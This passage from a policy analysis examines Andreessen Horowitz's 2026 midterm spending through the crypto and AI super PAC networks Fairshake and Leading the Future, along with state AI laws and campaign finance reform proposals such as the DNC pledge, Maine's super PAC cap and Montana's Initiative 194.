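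The first claim is easy to believe, since the order used the firm's argument about startups and McCune welcomed the order. The claim about a veto comes from one unnamed person who had left the government. That person may have been exaggerating, and officials may only have checked with McCune before they did anything, but even that would be more influence than almost any other company has.

Some of those officials had worked for the firm. Sriram Krishnan, a general partner for four years, advised the White House on AI until June 2026. Scott Kupor, a managing partner for more than 16 years, runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Peter Bowman-Davis, a former engineering fellow, was acting chief AI officer at the health department until March 2026.

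The firm has spent much less on federal lobbying than on elections. Its lobbying spending was $6.24 million from 2023 to 2025 and $660,000 in the first quarter of 2026, about 6 percent of the $115.5 million total. The Revolving Door Project also lists $385,000 in payments to five outside lobbying firms in that quarter. The $660,000 may include some or all of those payments.

Andreessen probably owes his access to the White House more to his support for Trump in 2024 and his help with the transition than to the $50 million for Leading the Future, which spends its money on Congress. A president might also want to consult him anyway because he is a famous investor, though Biden apparently didn't.

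Looking only at donations would therefore miss much of the firm's influence. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) makes this point about large companies in general. The less visible methods it describes include political connections and public advocacy, both of which Andreessen Horowitz uses.

### What Congress and the states did about AI

The firm's access to the president hasn't produced the law it wants. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026) argues that the industry turned to elections because it lost in Congress. The vote came before Leading the Future existed, so it shows how weak the industry's position was at the start but can't show whether the network's threats work.

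Later attempts to override state AI laws are more relevant. By November 2025, Republicans were looking for another way to block these laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override them for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None of these efforts had overridden the state laws by the election.

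Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a Democrat who helps lead his party's work on AI, said members of both parties disliked "preempting with nothing". Trahan, also a Democrat, was willing to negotiate over preemption as part of a wider bill, which is more than the industry had in 2025. Both the network's money and the growing number of state laws may have helped.

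Trump's order couldn't override state AI laws by itself. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports its view that only Congress could override them, if anyone can.

Meanwhile, states kept passing AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California had already passed SB 53, another safety law that Andreessen Horowitz had paid lobbyists to oppose.

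These laws count against the idea that the industry can frighten legislators into silence. But the RAISE Act became much narrower after the firm, OpenAI and others lobbied against the original. The firm paid one outside lobbyist $50,000 for work on the bill, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores. California's governor also vetoed two AI bills that the firm opposed, SB 1047 and AB 1064, a child safety bill. In the state capitals, ordinary lobbying seems to have got the firm more than attack ads did, for much less money.

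In Illinois, the firm's allies publicly disagreed over SB 315. An affiliate of Leading the Future supported the bill, while the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group to which the firm also belongs, criticised it. The journalist Ian Krietzberg suggested that the firm was hedging. Their disagreement makes the firm's successes harder to count, since one ally would have been pleased whatever the governor did.

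It's also too early to say what the 2026 spending achieved in Congress, because the candidates Leading the Future helped elect for the first time don't take their seats until January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the new Congress could agree on a federal standard. If it does, the group's allies in safe seats could help decide how strong that standard is.

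### What studies of votes have found

Research on older and smaller donations gives little support to the idea that money buys votes in Congress. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether contributions from political action committees affect how legislators vote. In about three-quarters of the tests, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to make legislators less supportive of the donors' positions.

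They also did their own analysis of House votes from 1978 to 1994, using the US Chamber of Commerce's 0-to-100 rating of each member. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees was associated with a change of at most two points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the rating by more than 30. When they compared each legislator's ratings only with that legislator's ratings in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

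"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" takes its title from a question that the economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972. If donations buy policies worth billions, why doesn't everyone give far more? In 2000 candidates, parties and groups raised about $3 billion, while the federal government spent $2 trillion. Two-fifths of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee. In the article, Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most donors, like people who give to charity, give because they care about the cause and can afford it.

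Most donations are probably like that, but Andreessen's are unusual. The executives in their sample gave about 0.05 percent of a year's pay to politics. Andreessen's $25 million for Leading the Future alone is about 1.3 percent of his fortune, which Forbes put at $1.9 billion in July 2026. He also has investments that depend on the cause he gives to, which few small donors do.

The old studies are also a poor guide to super PACs because the sums were much smaller then. In 2000, the average gift from a political action committee was $1,700, and committees spent only about $20 million nationwide on independent expenditures. Fairshake spent twice that in Ohio in 2024. A legislator would be unlikely to change her vote for $1,700, but we can infer little from that about what she would do to avoid a $10 million campaign against her.

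Ansolabehere and colleagues looked for legislators who voted differently when they received more money. Chamon and Kaplan's model suggests that this method may miss the most effective threats. A legislator who gives in to a threat early may never receive a donation or face an attack, so in the data she would look just like a colleague whom nobody had tried to influence.

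## Whether the spending amounts to a "new political infrastructure"

Joe Scarborough's word "infrastructure" fits the crypto network Fairshake well, because Fairshake has kept its money, staff and methods from one election to the next. It fits the AI network Leading the Future less well, because that network is little more than a year old and one of its main donors has already held back half of a promised gift. The word "new" is about half right, since other single-issue groups used most of the same methods first, but companies had never before put so much of their own money openly into federal elections.

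Scarborough didn't define the phrase, but the parties' own campaign groups are a reasonable standard for comparison. They raise very large sums, work in both state and federal races, and keep operating between elections. To count as separate from the parties, an industry network would also have to choose candidates without direction from party leaders.

### Size beside the parties' groups

In the spring the industry networks were about as rich as the parties' groups. David Moore compared their cash at the end of March 2026:

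| Super PAC | Cash on 31 March |
|---|---|
| MAGA Inc. | $347.8 million |
| Fairshake and its two affiliates | $170.4 million |
| Senate Leadership Fund (Republican) | $166.4 million |

Fairshake probably didn't keep matching the Senate Leadership Fund, the Senate Republicans' group. Fairshake collects much of its money early, and the nonprofit One Nation alone had given the Senate Leadership Fund almost $138 million by late October. That is nearly as much as Fairshake spent on the whole election, which White puts at $154.5 million.

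Crypto and AI super PACs together spent about $250 million. Crypto's share was $170.5 million, up from $133 million in 2024. The Intercept put the total raised for the elections at more than $16 billion, so the two industries' super PACs accounted for less than 2 percent of it. But White found that they concentrated 42 percent of their spending, or $105.6 million, on the Ohio and Nebraska Senate races and the Manhattan primary.

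Crypto groups also spent money on more seats, 100 compared with 67 in 2024, while the median amount per seat fell from $817,000 to $367,000. They spent about $150,000 on each of 26 seats. That amount rarely changes a result, but it lets a network introduce itself to a future member of Congress.

The larger totals in circulation need careful reading. In mid-October White's tracker showed $352.2 million at the two industries' committees and $182.6 million spent. Its figure for contributions, $526.6 million, also includes gifts to parties and candidates, and it counts donors broadly. White's chart from early summer listed Elon Musk at $85.2 million and Jeff Yass at $83.8 million, together equal to about a third of the $526.6 million. Both men have tech investments, but much of their giving was ordinary support for Republicans.

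Public Citizen counts only gifts from companies. Its *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* found that corporations had given $517 million to super PACs and similar committees by the end of March, compared with $184.1 million in the whole 2022 midterm cycle. Crypto, AI, other big tech and online betting companies gave $294 million of the $517 million. Public Citizen's *Corporations Pour Record-Smashing $737 Million Into 2026 Midterms* (2026) found that the total for all companies had reached $737 million by late October. That was 60 percent more than in 2024 and about 40 percent of all such corporate giving since *Citizens United*.

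The rise extends beyond tech and gambling. Companies in other industries had given $223 million by March, more than all corporations gave in 2022. MAGA Inc. received $120.6 million from companies, including $12.5 million from a pipeline operator and $5 million from a health insurer.

Public Citizen calls a super PAC "corporate supremacist" if it puts its business backers' interests above either party and is ready to support or attack candidates of both. It applies the label to Fairshake, Leading the Future and Win for America, a betting group funded by FanDuel and DraftKings. The label is hostile, but the definition is useful, and the networks describe themselves in similar terms. Leading the Future describes its aim on its website as "identifying, maintaining, and growing pro-AI candidates".

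Public Citizen names Andreessen Horowitz as the biggest corporate giver, with $51.65 million, but this figure looks wrong because it counts the founders' personal $50 million for Leading the Future as company money and leaves out the firm's gifts to Fairshake. These problems roughly cancel out in the overall total, but without the founders' gifts, Leading the Future had received almost no company money by March.

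### How the networks are built

Fairshake's parent fund and its two party affiliates pay for the advertising, and other groups do work that super PACs do badly. Coinbase launched Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit that publishes scorecards on politicians. The Cedar Innovation Foundation, a nonprofit founded in 2023, can campaign on policy without naming its donors. White (2026), in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*, notes that the foundation shared a spokesman with Fairshake and that CNBC had reported that Coinbase was one of its backers.

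The scorecards make the rest of the system work better by showing candidates what the industry wants, which they can't learn from Fairshake's ads because the ads seldom mention crypto. In 2024 Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan, joked that going from an F to an A seemed to cost $3 million. He was annoyed that Fairshake had backed his opponent, Elissa Slotkin, so his remark is poor evidence that anyone sold a grade, but it does show that candidates follow the grades and connect them with the money.

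Leading the Future copied this design within a few months of its launch, including the two party affiliates and the scorecard. It also involved some of the same people, including Josh Vlasto and Chris Lehane. Lehane, a Coinbase board member, helped establish Fairshake, then became an OpenAI executive and helped start Leading the Future. A new industry that wants its own network can therefore hire people who have already built one, which is a large part of what "infrastructure" should mean.

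The two industries' super PACs increasingly spent money on the same races. By mid-October White had found 24 contests with both crypto and AI money, up from 15 in early summer. Spending by the two industries in these contests had grown from $26.5 million to $72.8 million, two-fifths of everything their super PACs had spent by then.

Crypto groups spent on 100 seats and AI groups on 68. If each had chosen at random from the roughly 470 seats up for election, they would have overlapped in about 14. The actual number is clearly higher, but shared staff may not be the reason, since both industries favor open seats and likely winners. Even Public First, which was set up to oppose Leading the Future, was on the same side as crypto groups in the Nebraska Senate race and in Alabama's 2nd district. The fact that the two networks' Republican affiliates always backed the same candidate is still better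 evidence of joint planning.

### State races

State legislatures write most American AI law, so an industry worried about AI rules has good reason to spend there. Meta pledged $65 million for state contests through two groups, one of them for California alone, well above the $37.6 million Leading the Future spent on congressional races.

Two days before Scarborough's remarks, Bloomberg Law's *DraftKings, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz Flood Cash to State Races* (2026) named the firm in its headline alongside two companies with their own state campaigns. The article opens with a group funded by FanDuel and DraftKings that spent more than $2.2 million on ads against Rusty Glover, a gambling opponent running for Alabama's state senate in a district with fewer than 150,000 residents. The group also sent voters more than a dozen mailers attacking him.

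That comes to about $15 per resident. Spending at the same rate in a congressional district of around 750,000 people would cost $11 million, more than Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores. State candidates usually have small budgets and little name recognition, so a sum that would hardly matter in a Senate race can overwhelm them.

The firm's own part in state races is harder to trace in federal filings. One clear link is the $3 million that Leading the Future, then funded largely by Andreessen and Horowitz, sent to its Florida committee early in 2026. On the public record, Meta and the betting companies have been more involved in state politics than the networks a16z funds.

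### Independence from party leaders

The Senate Leadership Fund exists to elect Senate Republicans, whatever they think about crypto. Fairshake has shown that it will work against a party's interests to gain an ally. In 2024 it spent about $10 million each to help Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, Democrats in close Senate races that Republicans badly wanted to win.

It did nothing similar in 2026. White found that the crypto industry had spent no more than about $1 million on helping any one Democrat in a general election, and the largest of these sums went to three House members in safe or likely seats. The industry's biggest general election efforts, in Ohio and Nebraska, were both for Republican senators. Fairshake still intervened in Democratic primaries, but choosing between Democrats didn't threaten Republican control of either chamber.

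Some crypto donors had never liked helping Democrats. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who own the Gemini exchange, gave Fairshake $5 million in 2024. For 2026 they gave it nothing and put more than $21 million into the Digital Freedom Fund, which promises to help carry out President Trump's plans for crypto. The exchange Kraken also switched its support to that fund. Another new group, Fellowship PAC, also concentrates on Republicans.

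Fairshake may have moved right to keep its remaining donors, or because Democrats had become the main obstacle to the industry's bill in the Senate. Either way, it looks independent of Democratic leaders but much less independent of Trump, whose endorsement it promoted in Alabama. Leading the Future has a better claim to independence because it divided its spending evenly between the parties' races, but like Fairshake, it never paid for an ad against a Republican.

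### What earlier donors had already done

The Campaign Legal Center groups the AI companies with "Big Oil" and "Big Pharma", which it says have spent lavishly on elections and lobbying for decades. Crypto differed in how quickly a small industry caught up. In October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Crypto's Political Machine Amasses $263 Million to Rival Big Oil* (2025) reported that a handful of crypto super PACs were assembling $263 million, slightly more than the entire oil and gas industry had spent in the 2024 cycle. Part of that sum was only announced, and the crypto groups had spent about $170 million by election day, so the industry came closer to matching oil in the money it could spend than in its actual spending.

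AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, is the closest model for this method. Its super PAC also focuses on one issue, and pro-Israel groups intervened in both parties' primaries in 2026, often with ads about something else. Sledge writes that people had expected the AI networks to succeed AIPAC as the dominant group of this kind. But hundreds of candidates still accept donations through AIPAC, which gives it the advantage of a base of supporters who donate directly to politicians. Fairshake and Leading the Future depend instead on a few companies and rich individuals.

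Unions had the members too, and they were once among the largest midterm donors. *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026), a Brennan Center study, compared the top 40 donors in each midterm since that ruling. It found more money, more support for Republicans and less transparency, with crypto surging while labour disappeared from the list. *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the 40 largest donors of 2026 had given $2.4 billion by mid-October, a record for that point in a midterm.

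Labour's disappearance from the top 40 supports the idea that something has changed, although unions may not have given less, since other donors may have overtaken them. A union leader who spends members' dues on an election has to face those members afterwards, at least in principle, whereas Andreessen Horowitz answers to investors, who mainly want a return. The firm and its founders gave their largest known sums under their own names, which goes against the trend towards less transparency that the study found.

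George Soros and Musk each gave on a similar or larger scale, and each has his own super PAC, but their money works more like an addition to one party's budget. Musk's case also shows that such an operation can be fragile, because he alone decides each year whether it continues.

### Company money and personal causes

It makes little difference to a voter whether the money for an attack ad came from a firm protecting its investments or a billionaire who believes in a cause. The donor's purpose matters more to the politician it attacks.

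If a Republican senator learns that Soros's money will help his opponent, he can't do much about it, because Soros wants Democrats to win and no single vote would change that. But he could end a threat from Fairshake by supporting a crypto bill. A single-issue donor can therefore get more from politicians per dollar than a partisan donor can. This applies equally to AIPAC, whose donors are giving to a cause, so how narrow the demand is matters more than whether the donor is a company or a person.

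As an investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz has more reason to fund a political campaign than any one startup does. A friendlier AI law would help thousands of companies, but each startup would get only a small share of the benefit, so each has reason to let someone else fund the campaign. Andreessen Horowitz owns parts of hundreds of startups and gains from the benefit to each. It can therefore justify political spending that none of those companies could justify alone, and can keep spending as long as the expected return looks good.

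Most large companies have nevertheless held back. Weissman (2026), in *The Corporate Spending Surge*, suggests that they feared a backlash from consumers and from the candidates they opposed. A venture capital firm has less to fear from consumers, since its customers are founders and investors. OpenAI, which sells to the general public, insisted all summer that Leading the Future didn't speak for it. If Weissman is right, the firms most likely to copy a16z are those that face heavy regulation but have few ordinary customers, although the betting companies have gone ahead despite having millions of them.

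This case also blurs the distinction between a company and a person. Two individuals who say they believe in the cause gave the $50 million for Leading the Future, and the firm they run would benefit in the same way if it had given the money itself.

### What remains after November

Fairshake has already lasted beyond one election cycle, carrying over $64 million from 2024, a third of the $193 million it had at the start of 2026. Based on Grigera Naón's figures for their funds and spending, the crypto super PACs should have roughly $90 million left after this election. Some of that belongs to the newer Republican groups, and the Winklevoss gift was in bitcoin, so its value will change with bitcoin's price. Leading the Future has a little over $20 million.

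These reserves depend on very few donors. By White's figures, Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz had supplied $128 million of the $129 million in new money that Fairshake had raised by early 2026. Nearly all of the $75.1 million that Leading the Future had received by the end of March came from Andreessen Horowitz's founders and from Greg Brockman and his wife. If Coinbase stopped giving, Fairshake would lose its largest source of income, whereas a party that loses a major donor has many others to ask.

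The day after the 2024 election, a16z announced more than $23 million for the 2026 midterms. Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, and Grigera Naón both wrote the day after the 2026 vote, and neither mentions a similar pledge for 2028. Their silence is weak evidence that the firm is losing interest, since a donor might wait to see what the new Congress does. Fairshake's spokesman, Geoff Vetter, sounded as though the group would continue. He said members of Congress would have to choose whether to "protect consumers and American jobs or fight progress".

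Fewer lawmakers may now fear the reserve. In 2024 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career", and Sherrod Brown's defeat seemed to prove him right. Brown is now returning to the Senate, and White thinks lawmakers have much less reason to be afraid. Lang and Price add that some progressive Democrats won primaries partly by attacking their opponents' ties to crypto. But Fairshake has the money and staff to try again in 2028, and it can still be infrastructure even if lawmakers fear it less, as the parties' own super PACs are after a bad year.

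The AI networks' position is less secure. They had mostly stayed out of contested races by the autumn, and Leading the Future can't count on Brockman's second $25 million. Its reserve would pay for only about half of another campaign this size, so its survival now depends mainly on whether Andreessen and Horowitz want to fund it again.

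## What critics want done and what the law allows

A limit on gifts to super PACs would have stopped nearly all of Andreessen Horowitz's $115.5 million, but current court rulings prevent Congress from imposing one. Party rules and candidates' pledges face fewer legal obstacles, but those put forward would have stopped none of the money. John O'Farrell suggests that his former partners spend it on AI education and research, which would require their agreement but no new law.

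The estimates below assume that each rule had applied to the 2026 elections and that everyone had obeyed it.

| Rule | How much of the $115.5 million it would have stopped |
|---|---|
| Candidates refuse corporate PAC money | None |
| Nonprofits that fund super PACs name their donors | None |
| No super PACs in Democratic primaries | Less than $40 million |
| No company gifts to super PACs | About $47.5 million |
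| Nobody gives a super PAC more than $5,000 a year | About $110 million |

The figure for Democratic primaries is a rough estimate, because Fairshake and Leading the Future pool their donors' money.

### Party rules

The Democratic National Committee (DNC) took up the subject a month before the Times ranked the firm first. The DNC's *Proposed Resolutions for the Resolutions Committee on April 9, 2026* (2026) include a draft resolution about dark money that names AI and crypto committees and criticizes them for advertising on issues unrelated to their business, "misleading primary voters about the sources of funding and motivation".

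Zogby (2026), a DNC member for 33 years, reports in *A Major Taboo Was Broken at the DNC Last Weekend* that the committee removed the names of the industries. The committee also set aside a resolution about AIPAC, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats reject measure targeting dark money and AIPAC at spring meeting*. DNC chair Ken Martin called the result "a blanket repudiation" in an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

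Removing the names made the resolution a poor fit for Andreessen Horowitz, because the firm and its founders gave most of their money openly. Zogby uses "dark money" more loosely, to mean spending that escapes federal limits or reporting rules, which could include any super PAC.

Senator Bernie Sanders called the resolution "a start, but not enough", Common Dreams reported. He wanted the party to ban billionaire-funded super PACs from its primaries, and he named AI and crypto. That demand applies much better to the firm's spending, because it covers super PACs whether or not their donors are secret. Senator Elizabeth Warren had also called for party rules.

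A party can't carry out such a ban, though. It can decide whom to endorse and who appears in its debates, but a super PAC is a separate organisation with a constitutional right to advertise. The party could punish the candidates whom super PACs support, but those candidates can't stop the ads either, so a hostile donor could get a candidate thrown out by praising her on television.

Ro Khanna's proposal has the same problem. He wanted every Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 to pledge to "not have any super PAC spending" in the primary. Candidates can promise not to help a super PAC raise money, but they can't promise that nobody will spend money to support them.

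On 23 November the DNC announced a weaker rule that it can enforce. The party concedes in its *2028 Democratic Primary Process* that it has no legal authority to ban super PACs. Instead, presidential candidates who want to debate must sign a pledge to denounce advertising by super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits in the primary. Candidates must denounce any such ad that supports them or attacks a Democratic rival. Anyone who misses the deadline can't debate until they comply, as David Moore (2026) explains in *DNC Ties 2028 Debate Stage to a Pledge Against Dark Money*.

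The rule doesn't cover House or Senate primaries, so it wouldn't have affected any of the firm's midterm spending. If it had applied to the Manhattan House primary, Alex Bores's rivals would have had to denounce Leading the Future's ads against him, and Bores would have had to denounce Public First's ads for him. Both networks could still have kept spending.

The rule also has gaps that matter for 2028. A candidate has to denounce each organisation only once, using a standard statement, and doesn't have to do anything more if a super PAC spends a second $10 million supporting them. The rule also exempts ads that companies, unions and trade associations buy themselves, so Andreessen Horowitz could advertise for a candidate directly without the candidate having to say anything.

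The DNC's press release, *WTAS* (2026), cites support for the pledge from "every wing" of the party. Schneid (2026), in *To Debate in 2028, Democrats Will Have to Disavow Dark Money*, reports that experts questioned how the party would enforce the pledge and whether it would work. Rahmanan (2026), in *Progressives have seized the DNC's rulebook*, argues that the pledge forces every candidate to talk like a progressive while leaving them free to benefit from money they condemn. Still, a public denunciation would tell some voters who was paying for the ads, which Fairshake's ads rarely make clear.

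Senator Ruben Gallego, whom Fairshake helped elect in 2024, told the Associated Press in April that he could accept limits in primaries if they applied to everyone. He objected to Democrats "handcuffing ourselves" in general elections while Republicans kept using outside money. His worry is reasonable, because a party that gives up super PACs alone may lose seats to one that keeps them. Martin limited his plan to primaries for the same reason, according to Zogby. But that leaves out general elections like Ohio's, where crypto groups spent $64 million, and no Democratic rule could cover a Republican primary like Alabama's.

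### Refusing corporate PAC money

Many Democrats promise to refuse money from corporate PACs. Companies can't give to federal candidates, but they can set up a PAC that collects gifts from managers, employees and shareholders and passes on up to $5,000 per election. The campaign group End Citizens United, which started the pledge in 2018, says at least 100 members of the next Congress will refuse this money, according to TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026).

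Some corporate PAC money still reaches Democrats who pledged to refuse it. It comes through leadership PACs, which members of Congress set up to help their party's candidates. *How corporate PAC money gets to Democrats who swore it off* (Kalra, 2026) gives the example of Cait Conley, a Democrat running for a House seat in New York. Conley took the pledge but accepted $5,000 from a leadership PAC tied to Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House. That PAC had taken money from companies including Lockheed Martin. Democratic leadership PACs gave candidates $24 million by the end of June.

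Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that studies money in politics, told Kalra that this was very different from taking the money directly, because the company loses its connection to the candidate. He has a point, since a candidate may not know which companies gave to Jeffries's committee and so would have little reason to feel grateful to any of them.

Neither version of the pledge affects super PACs, because they don't donate to candidates. The donations to politicians that trackers list for Andreessen Horowitz came from its founders and staff as individuals, so a candidate could take the pledge and still accept $7,000 from Marc Andreessen.

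The pledge may even leave candidates more exposed to attack. In NOTUS's *The Struggle of Being a No-Corporate-PAC-Money Democrat* (2026), several members of Congress who took it said they or their staff spent 10 to 20 hours a week on fundraising calls. Representative Delia Ramirez of Illinois said AIPAC, AI and crypto groups would fund a primary challenger if she had too little in the bank, and that "it's really hard to beat $30 million".

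### What Congress could change

Stronger disclosure rules have the best legal prospects, since the Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements in *Citizens United*. Congress could require a nonprofit that gives to a super PAC to name its own large donors. The DISCLOSE Act, the best-known bill of this kind, has failed repeatedly since 2010.

Such a law would reveal more about Andreessen Horowitz's opponents than about the firm, because Public First relies on a nonprofit that doesn't intend to name most of its donors. A rule requiring ads to name their largest funders on screen would affect the firm more. Voters in Manhattan would have seen the names of Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman in the ad about immigration enforcement, without looking up a filing.

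Public financing would give candidates another source of money. If the government matched donations six to one, for example, 1,000 residents who gave $50 each would bring a candidate $350,000, including $300,000 from the government. Khanna told NOTUS that public financing would reduce the influence of business money, although he admitted that his own district gives him easy access to rich donors.

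Public financing wouldn't have stopped any of the firm's spending, but it could have weakened the threat, because a legislator who can afford to answer an attack has less reason to keep quiet about AI. But in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona scheme that gave publicly financed candidates extra money when opponents or outside groups outspent them, so a grant can't increase automatically when a super PAC buys $6 million of ads.

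Progressive Democrats also want to limit gifts to super PACs. Representative Summer Lee of Pennsylvania leads the Abolish Super PACs Act, and the Congressional Progressive Caucus has made these limits a priority. Lee's co-sponsors include Valerie Foushee, whom Public First's Democratic arm had supported.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump could veto any that pass. A limit would also conflict with *SpeechNow*, the 2010 ruling that struck down the old cap of $5,000 a year.

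A constitutional amendment could remove that obstacle. David Moore notes that the DNC's August 2025 resolution described the full solution as action by Congress, including an amendment to overturn rulings like *Citizens United*. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers and approval by 38 states, so it would need a lot of Republican support.

An amendment that let Congress restrict only corporations could stop the firm's gifts to Fairshake, but not gifts like the $50 million that Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future as individuals. The two men could also replace the firm's gifts with their own. To stop both kinds of gift, the amendment would have to allow limits on what individuals spend or give for independent advertising, and Congress would then have to set those limits.

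### The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling

The Court has moved in the opposite direction, ruling 6–3 on 30 June 2026 that parties may spend unlimited amounts in coordination with their candidates (Roll Call, *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits*, 2026). The dissent warned of "untold harm" to the political system. Bolster and von Spakovsky replied in *First Amendment wins at Supreme Court to the horror of liberal justices* (2026) that the majority was only promoting common sense.

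*What SCOTUS's Campaign Finance Ruling Means for Parties* (Campaigns & Elections, 2026) suggests that spending could now shift from super PACs to party committees. This would make little difference to Andreessen Horowitz, because the ruling was about what parties spend, not what donors may give them, and Andreessen had already given the Republican National Committee about the legal maximum. A donor who wants to spend $25 million still needs a super PAC. Party committees are also a poor tool for someone who mainly cares about crypto, because party leaders choose candidates to win seats.

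The ruling is a bad sign for anyone hoping to restrict super PACs, because the six justices who just struck down one of the remaining limits are unlikely to uphold a new one.

### Maine and Montana

Two states are testing how far they can restrict money in elections under the rulings. In November 2024, Maine voters approved a limit of $5,000 a year on donations to super PACs in state elections. A federal judge blocked it in 2025, and the appeals court in Boston heard arguments on 29 July 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*).

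The political case for the cap is that super PACs "elevate the voices of the wealthy few", as the Bangor Daily News opinion piece *Court should agree with Maine voters* (2026) puts it. The legal case has to be narrower, because the Supreme Court rejected arguments about unequal wealth in *Citizens United*.

One argument for capping donations to super PACs starts from the premise that independent advertising doesn't corrupt anyone. But suppose a donor offers a senator $10 million for the super PAC that supports her if she votes for a bill. That deal is corrupt even if the super PAC never discusses its ads with her. The judges in *SpeechNow* reasoned that donations to such groups can't corrupt because the groups' independent spending can't. This example seems to show that they were wrong. Opponents can reply that bribery laws already ban the deal, and that a cap would also stop many donations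 that involve no bargain.

The Supreme Court has never ruled on *SpeechNow* itself. If the Boston court upheld the cap, two appeals courts would disagree and the justices would probably have to settle the question. The law professor Lessig (2026) writes in *If not now, when?* that the Maine initiative "could end Super PACs". The initiative wouldn't have affected the firm's federal gifts, since states don't set the limits for federal elections. But a Supreme Court ruling upholding it would let Congress restore the old federal cap, which would have limited Andreessen and Horowitz to giving Leading the Future $20,000 between them over two years.

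Montana voters approved Initiative 194 on 3 November by 65 percent to 34, according to the Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). Unless a court intervenes, the measure will bar corporations from spending money to influence local, state or federal elections in Montana from 1 January 2027. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, whose paper helped inspire the measure, argues that companies have only the powers that states choose to give them. On this view, Montana can withhold the power to spend money on politics without restricting a company's right to speak.

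The majority in *Citizens United* had already rejected a similar idea, writing that a state can't make companies give up First Amendment rights in return for the advantages of incorporation. Supporters of the initiative say that never giving a company a power is different from making it give up a right, but the effect on the company is the same. In 2012 the Supreme Court also struck down an older Montana ban on corporate election spending without hearing oral arguments. *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that critics expect the justices to reject the new theory too.

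Several nonprofits and Montana's Republican Party sued to overturn the initiative on election night, before the Associated Press had called the result. The case is before William Mercer, a Trump-appointed judge (Winger, 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*). The initiative's sponsors have asked to defend it themselves now that the state's attorney general is out of the case (O'Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*). Hawaii passed a similar law in May, and opponents are challenging that in court too.

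Montana's law could have affected only a tiny part of the firm's money. Leading the Future's network spent $590,000 supporting Aaron Flint in one of the state's House districts. A court might have treated the super PAC as a corporation and stopped that spending. But individuals had supplied most of the network's money, and they could still have bought ads in their own names.

Narrower laws have also faced setbacks in court. In the autumn, a federal judge permanently blocked important parts of another Maine law, which banned election spending by companies under the influence of foreign governments, according to *Free Speech For People's Statement on the Federal District Court* (Erikson, 2026).

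### The case against limits

A ban can affect groups other than the donors who provoked it. Voters adopted Montana's Initiative 194 with large companies in mind, but it would also apply to a small nonprofit that wants to buy a newspaper ad. Plaintiffs suing over the initiative say it "silences organizations" that want to speak about ballot measures or support candidates, and that its vague terms leave them unsure what they may do. It exempts news companies, so officials or judges would have to decide which organizations qualify.

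Limits might also protect incumbents. A sitting member of Congress usually starts with a familiar name and a list of donors, while a challenger has to pay for attention. The members who would write a federal cap have an interest in making it harder to spend against them. Fairshake spent heavily against Sherrod Brown and Al Green while both were in office. But the AI and crypto networks mostly supported favourites, many of them incumbents, so a cap could have reduced spending for incumbents as much as spending against them.

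The objection that money would move elsewhere is harder to answer. If Congress limited gifts to super PACs and changed nothing else, a donor could give $25 million to a nonprofit that buys ads itself and doesn't publish its donors' names. Tax law doesn't let such a group make elections its main activity, but the nonprofit One Nation still gave almost $138 million to the Senate Republicans' super PAC. A cap would therefore need a disclosure law alongside it, or voters could know less about who pays for the ads than they do now.
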